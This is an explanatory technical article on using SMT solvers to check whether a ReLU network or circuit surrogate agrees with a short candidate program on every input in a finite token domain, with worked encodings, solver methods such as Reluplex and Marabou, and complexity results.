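# Checking with an SMT solver whether a ReLU network and a program agree on every input in a finite domain

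## What is compared, and what an SMT solver does

Equivalence checking tries to determine whether a trained neural network and a short program give the same answer for every input in a declared set. A network is a long list of numbers that training adjusted until the outputs matched a set of examples. Nobody can simply read a rule off those numbers, but anyone who knows the programming language can read a ten-line program. If the two agree on the whole set, a reader can reason about the program and apply the conclusions to the network's outputs on that set. One tool for this check is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which takes a logical formula with arithmetic in it and decides whether any values make the formula true.

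People usually test on a sample instead of running such a check, and a sample can mislead. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained small networks restricted so that a script can convert what they have learned into Python code. In the histogram task, the network must output, for each value in a list, the number of times that value occurs, so that [1, 5, 1, 2] gives [2, 1, 2, 1]. One of the resulting programs got every sequence in its test sample right, but given seven copies of the value 4, it returned six at every position. Training allowed both that symbol and that length. The program counted to seven correctly, but its last step could not output seven because no training example had required that answer.

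Failures like this can be very rare. Lee and colleagues ran a second histogram model of the same size on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. It got 42 wrong, or about one in 8,000, and each of those contained some value six or seven times. A uniform random sample of 2,000 inputs would miss all 42 about 78 per cent of the time.

### The network and its decision

A token is the unit of text a language model processes, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The vocabulary is the list of all tokens, each with its own number, and an input is a sequence of those numbers.

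A ReLU network turns such numbers into scores through layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f. The layer maps an input vector x to f(Ax + b), and its output is the input of the next layer. In a ReLU network, f is either the identity or ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), applied to each component separately. A ReLU therefore has two phases, active when its output equals its input and inactive when its output is zero. The network's other operations are all multiplication by constants and addition.

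Three ReLUs are enough to compute the larger of two numbers exactly, as one of Bollig's examples shows:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

Bollig then keeps the same structure but uses less tidy weights. The new network outputs 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). Someone who saw only those three results would probably call it a slightly noisy maximum. On (−5, −5), however, all three of its ReLUs are inactive, so it outputs the bias of the last layer, 0.07, instead of about −5.

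A network that chooses among several answers outputs a score for each, called a logit. The function argmax picks the answer with the highest logit. Logits can tie, so Bollig lets argmax return every answer with the highest logit and has the classifier take the one with the lowest index. Comparing a network with a program requires some rule like this, because otherwise the network has no definite answer when the highest logits tie.

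A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and most of them are irrelevant to any one behaviour. Neel Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, therefore compares only the logits of a small, fixed set T of candidate tokens. For the task of closing a quotation in Python code, T contains the single and the double quotation mark. The projected decision d(N, x) is the token in T to which the network N gives the highest logit on the input x. In this example, it shows which of the two marks the network prefers, but not whether the network would produce either, because the network might give a comma a higher logit than both. When T has only two tokens, a single output number and a threshold can replace the two logits.

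### The program, the domain and a small example

The network is compared with a reference program P, which takes the same input and chooses from the same set of answers. P is only a candidate program until it passes the check. The finite input domain D is the set of inputs that the claim covers, usually all sequences up to some length over a small vocabulary. A vocabulary of k tokens gives kⁿ sequences of length n, so D grows quickly with length. Agreement on every input in D is called bounded equivalence, and it implies nothing about inputs outside D.

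A toy case makes these definitions concrete. Let the vocabulary have two tokens, 0 for a letter and 1 for a quotation mark, and let D contain the eight sequences of length 3. The task is to decide whether a quotation is open at the end of the sequence. The reference program keeps a flag and flips it at every mark:

```
def P(tokens):
    is_open = False
    for t in tokens:
        if t == 1:
            is_open = not is_open
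    return is_open
```

The network has no flag and no loop. It adds up the three tokens, which gives the number of marks s, and then computes

y = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2)

Its answer is "open" when y > 1/2. In Bollig's notation, the first layer has three rows of weights (1, 1, 1) with biases 0, −1 and −2, and the second layer has one row (1, −2, 2) with bias 0. As s increases from 0, y rises until s = 1. Past s = 1 the middle ReLU is active and y falls, and past s = 2 the last ReLU is also active and y rises again, so y zigzags between 0 and 1.

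| s | Sequences | ReLU(s) | ReLU(s − 1) | ReLU(s − 2) | y | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not open | not open |
| 1 | 100, 010, 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | open | open |
| 2 | 110, 101, 011 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | not open | not open |
| 3 | 111 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | open | open |

The last two columns match in every row, and the rows cover all eight sequences, so the table already proves bounded equivalence for this pair. Bounded equivalence concerns only the answers, so it holds even though the program reads the tokens one at a time and the network takes them all at once.

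### From "always equal" to one disagreement

The basic problem an SMT solver works on is simplest for formulas without arithmetic. These formulas are built from propositional variables, which are letters such as p that stand for statements and are either true or false, joined by "and", "or" and "not". A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. For example, "(p or q) and not p" is satisfiable because it is true when p is false and q is true, but "p and not p" is unsatisfiable because it is false for either value of p. A program that decides whether such a formula is satisfiable is called a SAT solver.

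SMT lets arithmetic into the formula. In place of a letter there may now stand an arithmetic atom, which is a single comparison such as x > 2 or x + y ≤ 3. Barrett and Tinelli, in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, define the problem as deciding whether a formula is satisfiable with respect to a logical theory. The theory fixes what the symbols mean; in real arithmetic, for instance, x stands for a real number and the plus sign for ordinary addition. Take this formula:

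(p or x > 2) and (not p) and (x < 1)

Barrett and Tinelli concentrate on what they call the lazy approach, which combines a SAT solver with one or more theory solvers. The SAT solver first treats the two comparisons as true/false variables, ignoring their arithmetic meaning. It finds an assignment that satisfies the formula, with p false, "x > 2" true and "x < 1" true. It then passes the two comparisons to the theory solver, a procedure for arithmetic alone, which finds that no number is both above 2 and below 1. The SAT solver adds "not both of these" to the formula, searches again and finds no assignment left, so the formula is unsatisfiable. If x < 1 were replaced by x < 4, the theory solver would accept the first assignment and supply a value such as x = 3.

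None of this is specific to neural networks. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories: Introduction and Applications*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, lists hardware and software verification, test-case generation, scheduling and planning among the problems whose core has this logical form. Lee and colleagues used Z3, a popular general-purpose solver.

A solver gives one of three answers. "Satisfiable" means some values make the formula true, and the solver can return them. "Unsatisfiable" means no values do. "Unknown" means the solver stopped without deciding, perhaps because it reached a time limit or its methods cannot handle formulas of that kind.

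All of these answer a question about existence, whereas the claim about the network and the program is about every input: for all x in D, d(N, x) = P(x). Negation connects the two. The claim is false exactly when at least one input breaks it, so the formula to hand to the solver is the disagreement query:

there is an x in D such that d(N, x) ≠ P(x)

If the query is unsatisfiable, the network and the program agree on every input in D, which is bounded equivalence. If it is satisfiable, the solver's values include the tokens of a counterexample, a sequence on which the two disagree. If the solver returns "unknown", neither conclusion follows, however long it ran.

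In the quotation example, the solver receives three variables for the tokens, each restricted to 0 or 1. It also receives constraints that define y from the tokens through the three ReLUs, constraints that reproduce the program's flag, and a constraint that the two answers differ. This query is unsatisfiable. A cruder candidate program, which returns "open" whenever the sequence contains any mark, agrees with the network on five of the eight sequences. A tester who tried only 000, 010 and 111 would find no disagreement. The disagreement query for this candidate is satisfiable, and the solver would return 110, 101 or 011.

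The solver's answers are about the formula, which may not describe the program correctly. Lee and colleagues therefore treat a solution from Z3 as only a candidate counterexample until they have run the extracted Python program on that input and seen a wrong answer. A solution that fails this test is a spurious counterexample. They accept "unsatisfiable" as a result about the program only if the constraints describe its behaviour correctly on the domain. They count time-outs and "unknown" as inconclusive.

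### Circuits and explanations that can fail

The motivation for such checks comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Much of that work looks for circuits, which are parts of a larger model that are kept after the rest is removed and are meant to carry out one behaviour. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes training models in which each neuron connects to only a few others, then pruning each model to the smallest circuit that could still perform a given task. One such task was closing a Python string with the right quotation mark. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a simple algorithm for this task, remembering the mark that opened the string and repeating it at the end, and reports that the most interpretable models "appear to contain" circuits that implement exactly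 that algorithm.

It is hard to know how much to trust the word "appear". Somani notes that a quotation circuit might instead track the first or last mark, compute parity, compare a count with a threshold, weight marks by position, or rely on special cases that happen to work on short inputs. Several of these would give the same answer on most ordinary strings. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* cites earlier work in which similar pruning methods made models with random weights perform well on vision tasks, so a tidy circuit may be partly a product of the pruning.

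Somani responds in his essay *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* by arguing that claims about mechanisms should hold for every input in a bounded domain, without relying on sampling, and that a search should be able to refute a wrong claim by finding a concrete counterexample. He contrasts this aim with the pragmatic approach of Neel Nanda, who accepts partial understanding and judges progress by empirical feedback from real models.

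Somani announced a pipeline for producing and checking such explanations, called *Symbolic Circuit Distillation*, on the forum Hacker News on 6 January 2026. It starts from a circuit already pruned from a transformer for one behaviour. Because the circuit's operations can be hard to express as constraints, the pipeline trains a surrogate, a tiny ReLU network that must match the circuit on every input in the domain, typically sequences of 5 to 10 tokens over a small alphabet. It then searches for candidate programs in a DSL, a restricted language whose templates cover counters, toggles, threshold detectors and small state machines. An SMT solver either finds an input on which a candidate and the surrogate disagree or proves that none exists. The researcher supplies the domain, the candidate tokens and the templates, so the method tests explanations of a behaviour chosen in advance.

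The announcement listed quote closing and bracket-depth detection as already working. In the paper that followed in May, the solver proved a compact program for the bracket task equivalent to the surrogate over the whole domain. But for the quotation task, it found a counterexample to a program that had matched every example used to select it, and no other program in that family of templates passed either. A more complicated program might still pass, since the search covered only the templates Somani had chosen.

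## Turning the input domain and the ReLU network into constraints

The disagreement query for the quotation example must encode the eight sequences, the network and the program as constraints that a solver accepts. The constraints for the sequences and the network are correct if every sequence in D gives a solution containing the network's true output, and there are no other solutions. If they allow extra solutions, the solver returns counterexamples that are not valid inputs, which a researcher can notice by running them. Excluding correct solutions is more dangerous, because it can make the query unsatisfiable when a disagreement exists, and the solver's answer gives no sign of the error.

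### Sequences as variables

The most direct encoding gives each position an integer variable, here t₁, t₂ and t₃ with 0 ≤ tᵢ ≤ 1 and s = t₁ + t₂ + t₃. Declaring the tokens as real numbers between 0 and 1 instead would let the solver set them to 1, 0.7 and 0, so that s = 1.7. The network's formula then gives y = 1.7 − 2(0.7) = 0.3, which means "not open". The program flips its flag only at tokens equal to 1, so it flips once and returns "open". The solver would report this as a disagreement, even though the input is outside the domain, where every token is either a letter (0) or a mark (1).

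Declaring the inputs as integers without constraining their range causes the same problem. The input (3, 0, 0) gives s = 3, so the network outputs "open", but the program finds no 1 and returns "not open".

However, allowing real-valued tokens can add solutions but cannot remove any, because the range from 0 to 1 includes 0 and 1. If no real values satisfy the query, no sequence does either. Mixed-integer solvers, which handle linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers, rely on this. They solve the easier real-valued problem first and deal with fractions only if they appear.

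Adding up the tokens works here because a mark counts as 1 and a letter as 0. Usually a token's number is just a label, so a bracket numbered 7 isn't larger in any meaningful sense than a comma numbered 3. Language models therefore look up each token v in a table to get a list of numbers Eᵥ, called its embedding, and calculate with that instead.

One-hot variables suit this lookup. For each position i and token v there is a Boolean bᵢᵥ, which is true when position i holds token v. An exactly-one constraint says that some token occupies the position (bᵢ₁ or bᵢ₂ or … or bᵢₖ) and that no two tokens share it, which takes k(k − 1)/2 exclusions for a vocabulary of k tokens. If the variables are numbers restricted to 0 and 1, one equation per position does the same job: bᵢ₁ + … + bᵢₖ = 1. The embedding at position i is then

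eᵢ = bᵢ₁E₁ + bᵢ₂E₂ + … + bᵢₖEₖ

This is linear because the entries of E are fixed after training and only the b's vary. Restricting the b's to 0 and 1 matters as much as it did for s. Otherwise, if a letter has the embedding (0.2, −1) and a mark has (0.9, 0.4), setting both of their b's to one half would give (0.55, −0.3), which is not the embedding of any token.

With an integer variable xᵢ, the lookup instead takes k implications of the form "if xᵢ = v then eᵢ = Eᵥ". This encoding describes the same domain as the one-hot encoding but uses one variable per position rather than k, and it makes it easy to state that two positions hold the same token. The advantage of one-hot variables is that the solver's Boolean search can work on the tokens directly.

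D usually contains sequences of several lengths, whereas a ReLU network has a fixed number of inputs. One can either pose a separate query for each length and require all of them to be unsatisfiable, or fill the unused positions with a padding token. Padding requires a constraint that if position i holds padding, so does position i + 1. Otherwise the solver can return a sequence with padding between two symbols. In the histogram domain of Lee and colleagues, six symbols and a padding token in seven positions allow 7⁷ = 823,543 assignments, more than half of which are not inputs. One of these is all padding, which can be excluded by requiring the first position to hold a real symbol.

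Padding must also have the same effect in the formula as in the network. In the quotation network, a padding token can count as 0 because it then adds nothing to s. A trained network may have a separate embedding for padding, which the formula must then include.

### Layers and the final choice

Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, compare two networks with each other, but their encoding of each network works just as well when the other side is a program. Every hidden neuron gets two variables, z for the value that enters the ReLU and h for the value that leaves it. A row of weights a₁, …, aₙ with bias b becomes a linear equation, and the ReLU becomes a choice between two cases:

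z = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0)

The next layer has the same two kinds of constraint, with the h's in place of the x's. Everything except the "or" is linear arithmetic, so the "or" causes most of the difficulty the network adds to the query.

An if-then-else expression states the same choice more compactly. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used this form when they gave networks to general-purpose SMT solvers. In SMT-LIB, the input language these solvers share, the whole quotation network takes a few lines:

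```
(define-fun relu ((z Int)) Int (ite (>= z 0) z 0))
(declare-const t1 Int)
(declare-const t2 Int)
(declare-const t3 Int)
(assert (and (<= 0 t1 1) (<= 0 t2 1) (<= 0 t3 1)))
(define-fun s () Int (+ t1 t2 t3))
(define-fun y () Int
  (+ (relu s) (* (- 2) (relu (- s 1))) (* 2 (relu (- s 2)))))
(define-fun network_open () Bool (> (* 2 y) 1))
```

The `assert` line encodes the finite domain, and `ite` means if-then-else. The last line writes the threshold y > 1/2 as 2y > 1 to keep every number whole. Trained weights are rarely whole numbers, so for a trained network z, h and y would be reals, and only the tokens would be integers or Booleans.

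Other piecewise-linear activation functions can be encoded the same way. Eleftheriadis and colleagues encode hard tanh, which clips its input to the range −1 to 1, as a choice among three cases. They also point out that most solvers cannot handle exponentials. This rules out a direct encoding of softmax, the function that turns scores into weights in a transformer's attention layers.

The last step converts logits into a decision, and here ties need care. Number the candidate tokens 1 to m, with logits y₁ to yₘ. Under Bollig's rule that the lowest index wins, the decision is j exactly when

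yⱼ > yᵢ for every i < j, and yⱼ ≥ yᵢ for every i > j

With the single quotation mark as token 1 and the double as token 2, the decision is "single" when y₁ ≥ y₂ and "double" when y₂ > y₁. If the encoding uses ≥ in both places, both decisions satisfy the constraints on a tie, and the solver may return a spurious counterexample by choosing the one that differs from the program's answer. If it uses > in both places, a tied input satisfies neither decision and is excluded from the query, so the solver misses any real disagreement there. The tie-breaking rule also has to match the code that runs the network.

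### A 0/1 variable for each ReLU

Mixed-integer solvers have no "or", so they need another way to express the two cases. The usual approach adds a variable d that is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, use this form to find the smallest change to a person's data, for instance in a loan application, that would reverse a network's decision. It requires a lower bound l and an upper bound u on z. If l is below 0 and u is above 0, the constraints are:

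h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l(1 − d), d ∈ {0, 1}

When d = 1, the fourth inequality becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this forces h = z, and since h ≥ 0, z cannot be negative. When d = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and since h ≥ z, z cannot be positive. The fourth then becomes 0 ≤ z − l, which always holds. The constraints are therefore exact, even though each is a single linear inequality.

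For ReLU(s − 2) in the quotation network, s runs from 0 to 3, so z = s − 2 runs from l = −2 to u = 1. The four inequalities become h ≥ 0, h ≥ s − 2, h ≤ d and h ≤ s − 2d.

| s | z | With d = 0 | With d = 1 | ReLU(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | h = 0 | impossible: h ≤ −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | h = 0 | impossible: h ≤ −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | h = 0 | h = 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | impossible: h ≥ 1 and h ≤ 0 | h = 1 | 1 |

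At s = 2 both values of d are possible, which does no harm because they give the same h.

Wrong bounds do a lot of harm. If someone set u to 0.5, then s = 3 would need h ≥ 1 and h ≤ 0.5, and the sequence 111 would silently disappear from the domain. It is tempting to avoid this by using some enormous number for both bounds, and Katz and colleagues did so when they tested Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer problems. That is safe if the number is large enough, but it makes the search slower. A mixed-integer solver begins by letting d take any value from 0 to 1, and the constraints then reduce to an upper limit on h:

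h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With the correct bounds, h can be at most 1/3 when z = −1, which is near the true value of 0. With l = −100 and u = 100, h can be as large as 49.5, so the constraints barely restrict h until the solver assigns a value to d.

Sälzer and Lange (2022) note in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that suitable bounds may not exist when the inputs are unbounded. They always exist for a finite domain of tokens.

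### Bounds that settle a phase in advance

Interval arithmetic computes correct bounds one layer at a time, with little computation. To get the lower bound on a neuron's value before ReLU, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower bound of its input and each negative weight by the upper bound, then sums these products and the bias. For the upper bound, it swaps the two input bounds. Applying ReLU to both results gives the bounds on h, which are the input bounds for the next layer.

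In the quotation network, the input to ReLU(s) lies between 0 and 3, so this ReLU is always active and the encoder can replace it with h = s, without an "or" or the variable d. In general, a ReLU needs no case split if l ≥ 0, because it is always active, or if u ≤ 0, because its output is always zero. The other two ReLUs have inputs from −1 to 2 and from −2 to 1, and their phases depend on the sequence.

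The bounds get looser with depth. The three hidden values lie in [0, 3], [0, 2] and [0, 1], so interval arithmetic puts y = h₁ − 2h₂ + 2h₃ between −4 and 5, although its true range is 0 to 1. Reaching 5 would require both h₁ = 3, which needs s = 3, and h₂ = 0, which needs s ≤ 1. Interval arithmetic allows this combination because it treats the three values as unrelated. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that each neuron's bounds are computed from the worst case for that neuron in the previous layer, and the worst cases for different neurons can conflict.

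They remedy this by replacing each undecided ReLU with the linear limits above (h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper limit on h), then minimising and maximising each neuron's value subject to them. For the quotation network, this puts y between −2/3 and 5/3. This method solves two optimisation problems per neuron, whereas interval arithmetic computes two sums, but it can be worthwhile if it determines the phases of ReLUs that the search would otherwise have to try both ways.

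### Searching over the remaining phases

Once every ReLU has a phase, the network is a single linear formula and the remaining constraints are linear too. Solvers check whether these constraints can all be satisfied using the simplex method, which gives every variable a value so that all the equations hold. When a value is outside its bounds, the method moves it back and adjusts others to keep the equations true. It returns a solution when every value is within its bounds, or "unsatisfiable" when a value is out of bounds and no other variable can move within its own bounds to bring it back.

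In the lazy approach, the SAT solver chooses the phases and simplex acts as the theory solver. Suppose the question is whether y can ever exceed 1 in the quotation network. Two ReLUs are undecided, so there are four combinations:

| ReLU(s − 1) | ReLU(s − 2) | What the phases require | y | Can y exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | active | s ≤ 1 and s ≥ 2 | none | no such s |
| inactive | inactive | s ≤ 1 | s | no |
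| active | inactive | 1 ≤ s ≤ 2 | 2 − s | no |
| active | active | s ≥ 2 | s − 2 | no, since s ≤ 3 |

All four fail, so the answer is "unsatisfiable". In the top row, the two phases contradict each other regardless of the question about y, so the SAT solver rules out the pair for the rest of the search. In a network with 20 undecided ReLUs, one such conflict between two of them removes 2¹⁸ = 262,144 of the 2²⁰ phase combinations.

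The solver can also use bounds to avoid the conflict. Setting ReLU(s − 1) to inactive gives s ≤ 1, so s − 2 is at most −1. The solver can therefore infer by interval arithmetic that ReLU(s − 2) is inactive, without making a second choice.

Whole-number tokens add another kind of split. To check whether y can lie between 0.2 and 0.4, the solver first runs simplex, which finds an answer in the region where y = 2 − s, such as s = 1.7 again. Because s must be whole, the solver then tries s ≤ 1 and s ≥ 2 separately, and neither works in that region. It must rule out the fractional answers in the other regions the same way before it can return "unsatisfiable".

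### Reluplex and Marabou

SMT solvers were used to check neural networks before Reluplex, though only very small ones. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) traces the idea to Pulina and Tacchella, who approximated smooth activation functions with straight-line segments. Pulina and Tacchella's case study had three hidden neurons, and their later comparison of solvers went up to 20. Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, wanted to check 45 prototype networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. The inputs were distances, angles and speeds, so they could not run the networks on every input.

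A general-purpose solver handles each ReLU as an "or" and may have to go through the combinations of cases. On eight simple queries about two of the aircraft networks, Z3 solved none within four hours, while Reluplex solved all eight. Katz and colleagues say the general-purpose solvers failed because they lack direct support for ReLUs and use exact arithmetic.

Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", extends the simplex method to handle ReLUs directly. Just as simplex lets a variable be temporarily out of bounds, Reluplex lets h temporarily differ from ReLU(z). It later repairs the difference by changing h to match z, or sometimes by changing z to match h. It splits a ReLU into its two phases only if that ReLU has to be repaired repeatedly, a strategy called lazy splitting. In the experiments, the fifth repair triggered the split.

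Katz and colleagues give an example with two ReLUs, one receiving the input x and the other −x. For x between 0 and 1, the network's output equals x, and the query is whether that output can be at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0, so the network's output is too small, and it raises it to 0.5. To satisfy the equation for the network's output, it then sets one ReLU's output h to 0.5. This violates the ReLU constraint because that ReLU's input z is still 0, so Reluplex raises z to 0.5 as well. This forces x to be 0.5, and the other ReLU now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found a solution without splitting.

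When Reluplex does split a ReLU, it keeps recalculating bounds from the current equations. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10 per cent of the ReLUs settled all the others. If the bounds contradict each other, Reluplex identifies the split that caused the contradiction. For example, if eight splits are in force and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo the last three without trying their alternatives.

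A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of phases, but Reluplex proved one property on 41 such networks with about 1.5 million splits in total, or roughly 37,000 per network. It timed out on four other networks for the same property.

Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. According to Urban and Miné, it can also split the range of inputs into smaller regions and solve these in parallel. It bounds each neuron with formulas in the network's inputs, which preserves some of the dependencies between neurons that interval arithmetic loses. In the quotation network, such a formula would preserve the fact that h₁ and h₂ both depend on s. In the experiments Urban and Miné review, Marabou generally outperformed Reluplex and verified all the aircraft benchmarks within a one-hour limit for each.

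### What NP-completeness means for a small network

Katz and colleagues also stated that the underlying problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a ReLU network has any input that satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

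The proof of hardness turns logic into a network. It starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about formulas made of clauses such as "p or q or not r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, that clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r))

which is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if all are false. Adding up the outputs for n clauses gives n exactly when every clause is true. Asking whether the network can output n is therefore the same as asking whether the formula is satisfiable. Katz and colleagues first build this for inputs restricted to 0 and 1, which is also how one-hot tokens work, and then add further ReLUs to deal with real-valued inputs.

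Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the original proof and repaired them. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but they did not show that some suitable input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the phases, which leaves a linear problem that can be solved in polynomial time. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so using a shallow surrogate does not avoid the hardness.

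Their argument does show that, for real-valued inputs, the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs there are. With token inputs, the problem can be hard even without ReLUs. For example, if the output is a weighted sum of 0/1 inputs, deciding whether it can equal a given number is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

NP-completeness concerns how the worst case grows as networks and inputs get larger. It doesn't imply how long any one query takes, or that a network with k undecided ReLUs needs 2ᵏ steps. A finite domain also limits how many combinations of phases are needed, because each sequence determines the phase of every ReLU except those whose input is exactly zero, where either phase gives the same output. A surrogate with 40 undecided ReLUs has about 1.1 trillion combinations of phases, but if D consists of the 1,024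 sequences of ten tokens over a vocabulary of two, at most 1,024 combinations are needed to cover it. A search that tries phases before tokens without using this limit can do far more work than the domain requires.

### Where verifiers stand

Verification tools have developed considerably since Reluplex, and an annual competition compares them. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) rank seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The networks posed range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, but a tool may time out on many of the problems. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. Wooding's *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (2026) announced the next competition for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon.

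The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, relies mainly on linear bounds, which it calculates for the whole network on a graphics processor. It splits inputs or phases when the bounds are too loose to decide the question. NeuralSAT, which came second, is closer to an SMT solver. It uses the same kind of Boolean search that learns from conflicts, but it tests an approximation of the network where Z3 would test the linear constraints exactly. Marabou was not among the ranked tools.

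Typical competition problems let each input vary over a continuous range, such as every image within a small distance of a given one. A researcher could encode a token domain this way by letting each one-hot variable range from 0 to 1. If the tool proved that there was no disagreement, the proof would cover every sequence. If it found a disagreement, the input might be half letter and half mark, and the tool would have to split the ranges further. The competition's format also consists of a network and linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, with no obvious place for a program that has loops and flags. Z3 is much slower on large networks, but it accepts whole-number tokens, the ReLUs and the program's logic in the same formula.

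## Turning the candidate program into constraints

The network's half of the disagreement query is a list of constraints that must all hold at once. A Python program runs one line after another and reuses its variable names. The line `count = count + 1` increases `count` by one when Python runs it, but it has no solution as an equation. If an encoder copied it into the query unchanged, the query would be unsatisfiable for every network, and the solver would seem to prove that every network agrees with the program.

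### Assignments, branches and loops

The encoder gives each assignment a fresh variable. For the line `count = count + 1`, it uses count₀ for the value of `count` before the line and count₁ for the value after it, so the constraint is count₁ = count₀ + 1. Later lines refer to count₁.

A branch becomes an if-then-else term. If the program adds one only when the token x is a quotation mark, the constraint is

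count₁ = ite(x = 1, count₀ + 1, count₀)

The final count₀ is easy to forget because the Python has no `else`. Without it, the solver could assign count₁ any value when x is a letter.

For a loop over the tokens, the encoder writes one copy of the body for each position, a step called unrolling. Let xₜ be the token at position t (the t₁, t₂ and t₃ of the network's encoding) and let oₜ be the value of the flag `is_open` after that token. For length 3, the toggle program becomes

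o₀ = false

o₁ = ite(x₁ = 1, not o₀, o₀)

o₂ = ite(x₂ = 1, not o₁, o₁)

o₃ = ite(x₃ = 1, not o₂, o₂)

The program's answer is o₃. On the sequence 110, o₁ is true and both o₂ and o₃ are false, so the answer is "not open". In SMT-LIB each line is one definition, such as `(define-fun o1 () Bool (ite (= t1 1) (not o0) o0))`. The intermediate names keep the formula short, because each oₜ uses the previous one twice. Without these names, a single expression for o₁₀ would contain o₀ 1,024 times.

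Unrolling a system for a solver comes from bounded model checking, which Armin Biere and colleagues introduced in 1999 and applied to hardware designs. To check whether a system can reach a bad state within k steps, they wrote k copies of the rule for one step and gave the resulting formula to a SAT solver. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no run of up to k steps reaches the bad state, though a longer one might. Tools such as CBMC later unrolled loops in C programs the same way.

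The toggle loop runs once per token, so three copies of its body reproduce it exactly for inputs of length 3. The number of times a `while` loop runs can depend on the input, and too few copies would cut some runs short. CBMC can detect this with an unwinding assertion, which checks that no input needs another pass through the loop.

### Constraints for each construct in the DSL

Somani builds candidate programs from six constructs. Each has a short constraint form:

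| Construct | Python | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Token predicate | `p = t in {1, 3}` | pₜ = (xₜ = 1 or xₜ = 3) |
| Counter | `if p: c += 1` | cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + ite(pₜ, 1, 0) |
| Toggle | `if p: o = not o` | oₜ = ite(pₜ, not oₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁) |
| Threshold detector | `h = c >= 2` | hₜ = (cₜ ≥ 2) |
| Guarded update | `if p: r = t` | rₜ = ite(pₜ, xₜ, rₜ₋₁) |
| State machine | `q = table[q][t]` | qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, xₜ) |

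The function δ is the state machine's transition table. The encoder writes it as nested if-then-else terms, one case for each pair of state and token.

Many tasks need several of these together. A program that checks for balanced brackets can keep a counter d that rises at "(" and falls at ")", but d ends at 0 for both "()" and ")(". A guarded update fixes this by setting a flag, bad, to true once d drops below 0 and keeping it true: badₜ = badₜ₋₁ or (dₜ < 0). The brackets balance if bad is false and d is 0 at the end.

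A state machine can express distinctions that a simple guarded update misses. Suppose 0 is a letter, 1 a single quotation mark and 2 a double one, and the program has to return the mark that opened the current string. The state q is 0 outside a string and otherwise equals the opening mark, so

qₜ = ite(qₜ₋₁ = 0, xₜ, ite(xₜ = qₜ₋₁, 0, qₜ₋₁))

In the state machine, a double mark inside a single-quoted string leaves the state unchanged. A cruder candidate that stores the last mark, rₜ = ite(xₜ ≠ 0, xₜ, rₜ₋₁), agrees with the state machine on the sequence 1, 0, 0. But on 1, 0, 2 it returns 2 (the double mark), while the state machine returns 1 (the single mark).

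All six constructs need only Boolean logic and linear integer arithmetic, which the solver already handles for the network. Restricting a language can also reduce the number of inputs to check. For example, a program built only from minimum and maximum operations sorts every array of length 3 if it sorts the eight arrays of zeros and ones (documentation of the sorting library djbsort, 2026).

### Where the formula can differ from the Python

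People who use the result will read the Python, so the formula must reproduce what Python does on every input in D, including where the author of the program overlooked something. Early returns are an easy place to go wrong. This program returns the first quotation mark in a sequence:

```
def first_mark(tokens):
    for t in tokens:
        if t != 0:
            return t
    return 0
```

An encoder that treats `return t` as an ordinary assignment produces rₜ = ite(xₜ ≠ 0, xₜ, rₜ₋₁), which is the last mark. The formula needs a second variable that records whether the program has already returned:

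rₜ = ite(xₜ ≠ 0 and not doneₜ₋₁, xₜ, rₜ₋₁)

doneₜ = doneₜ₋₁ or (xₜ ≠ 0)

On 1, 0, 2 the corrected formula gives 1, as Python does.

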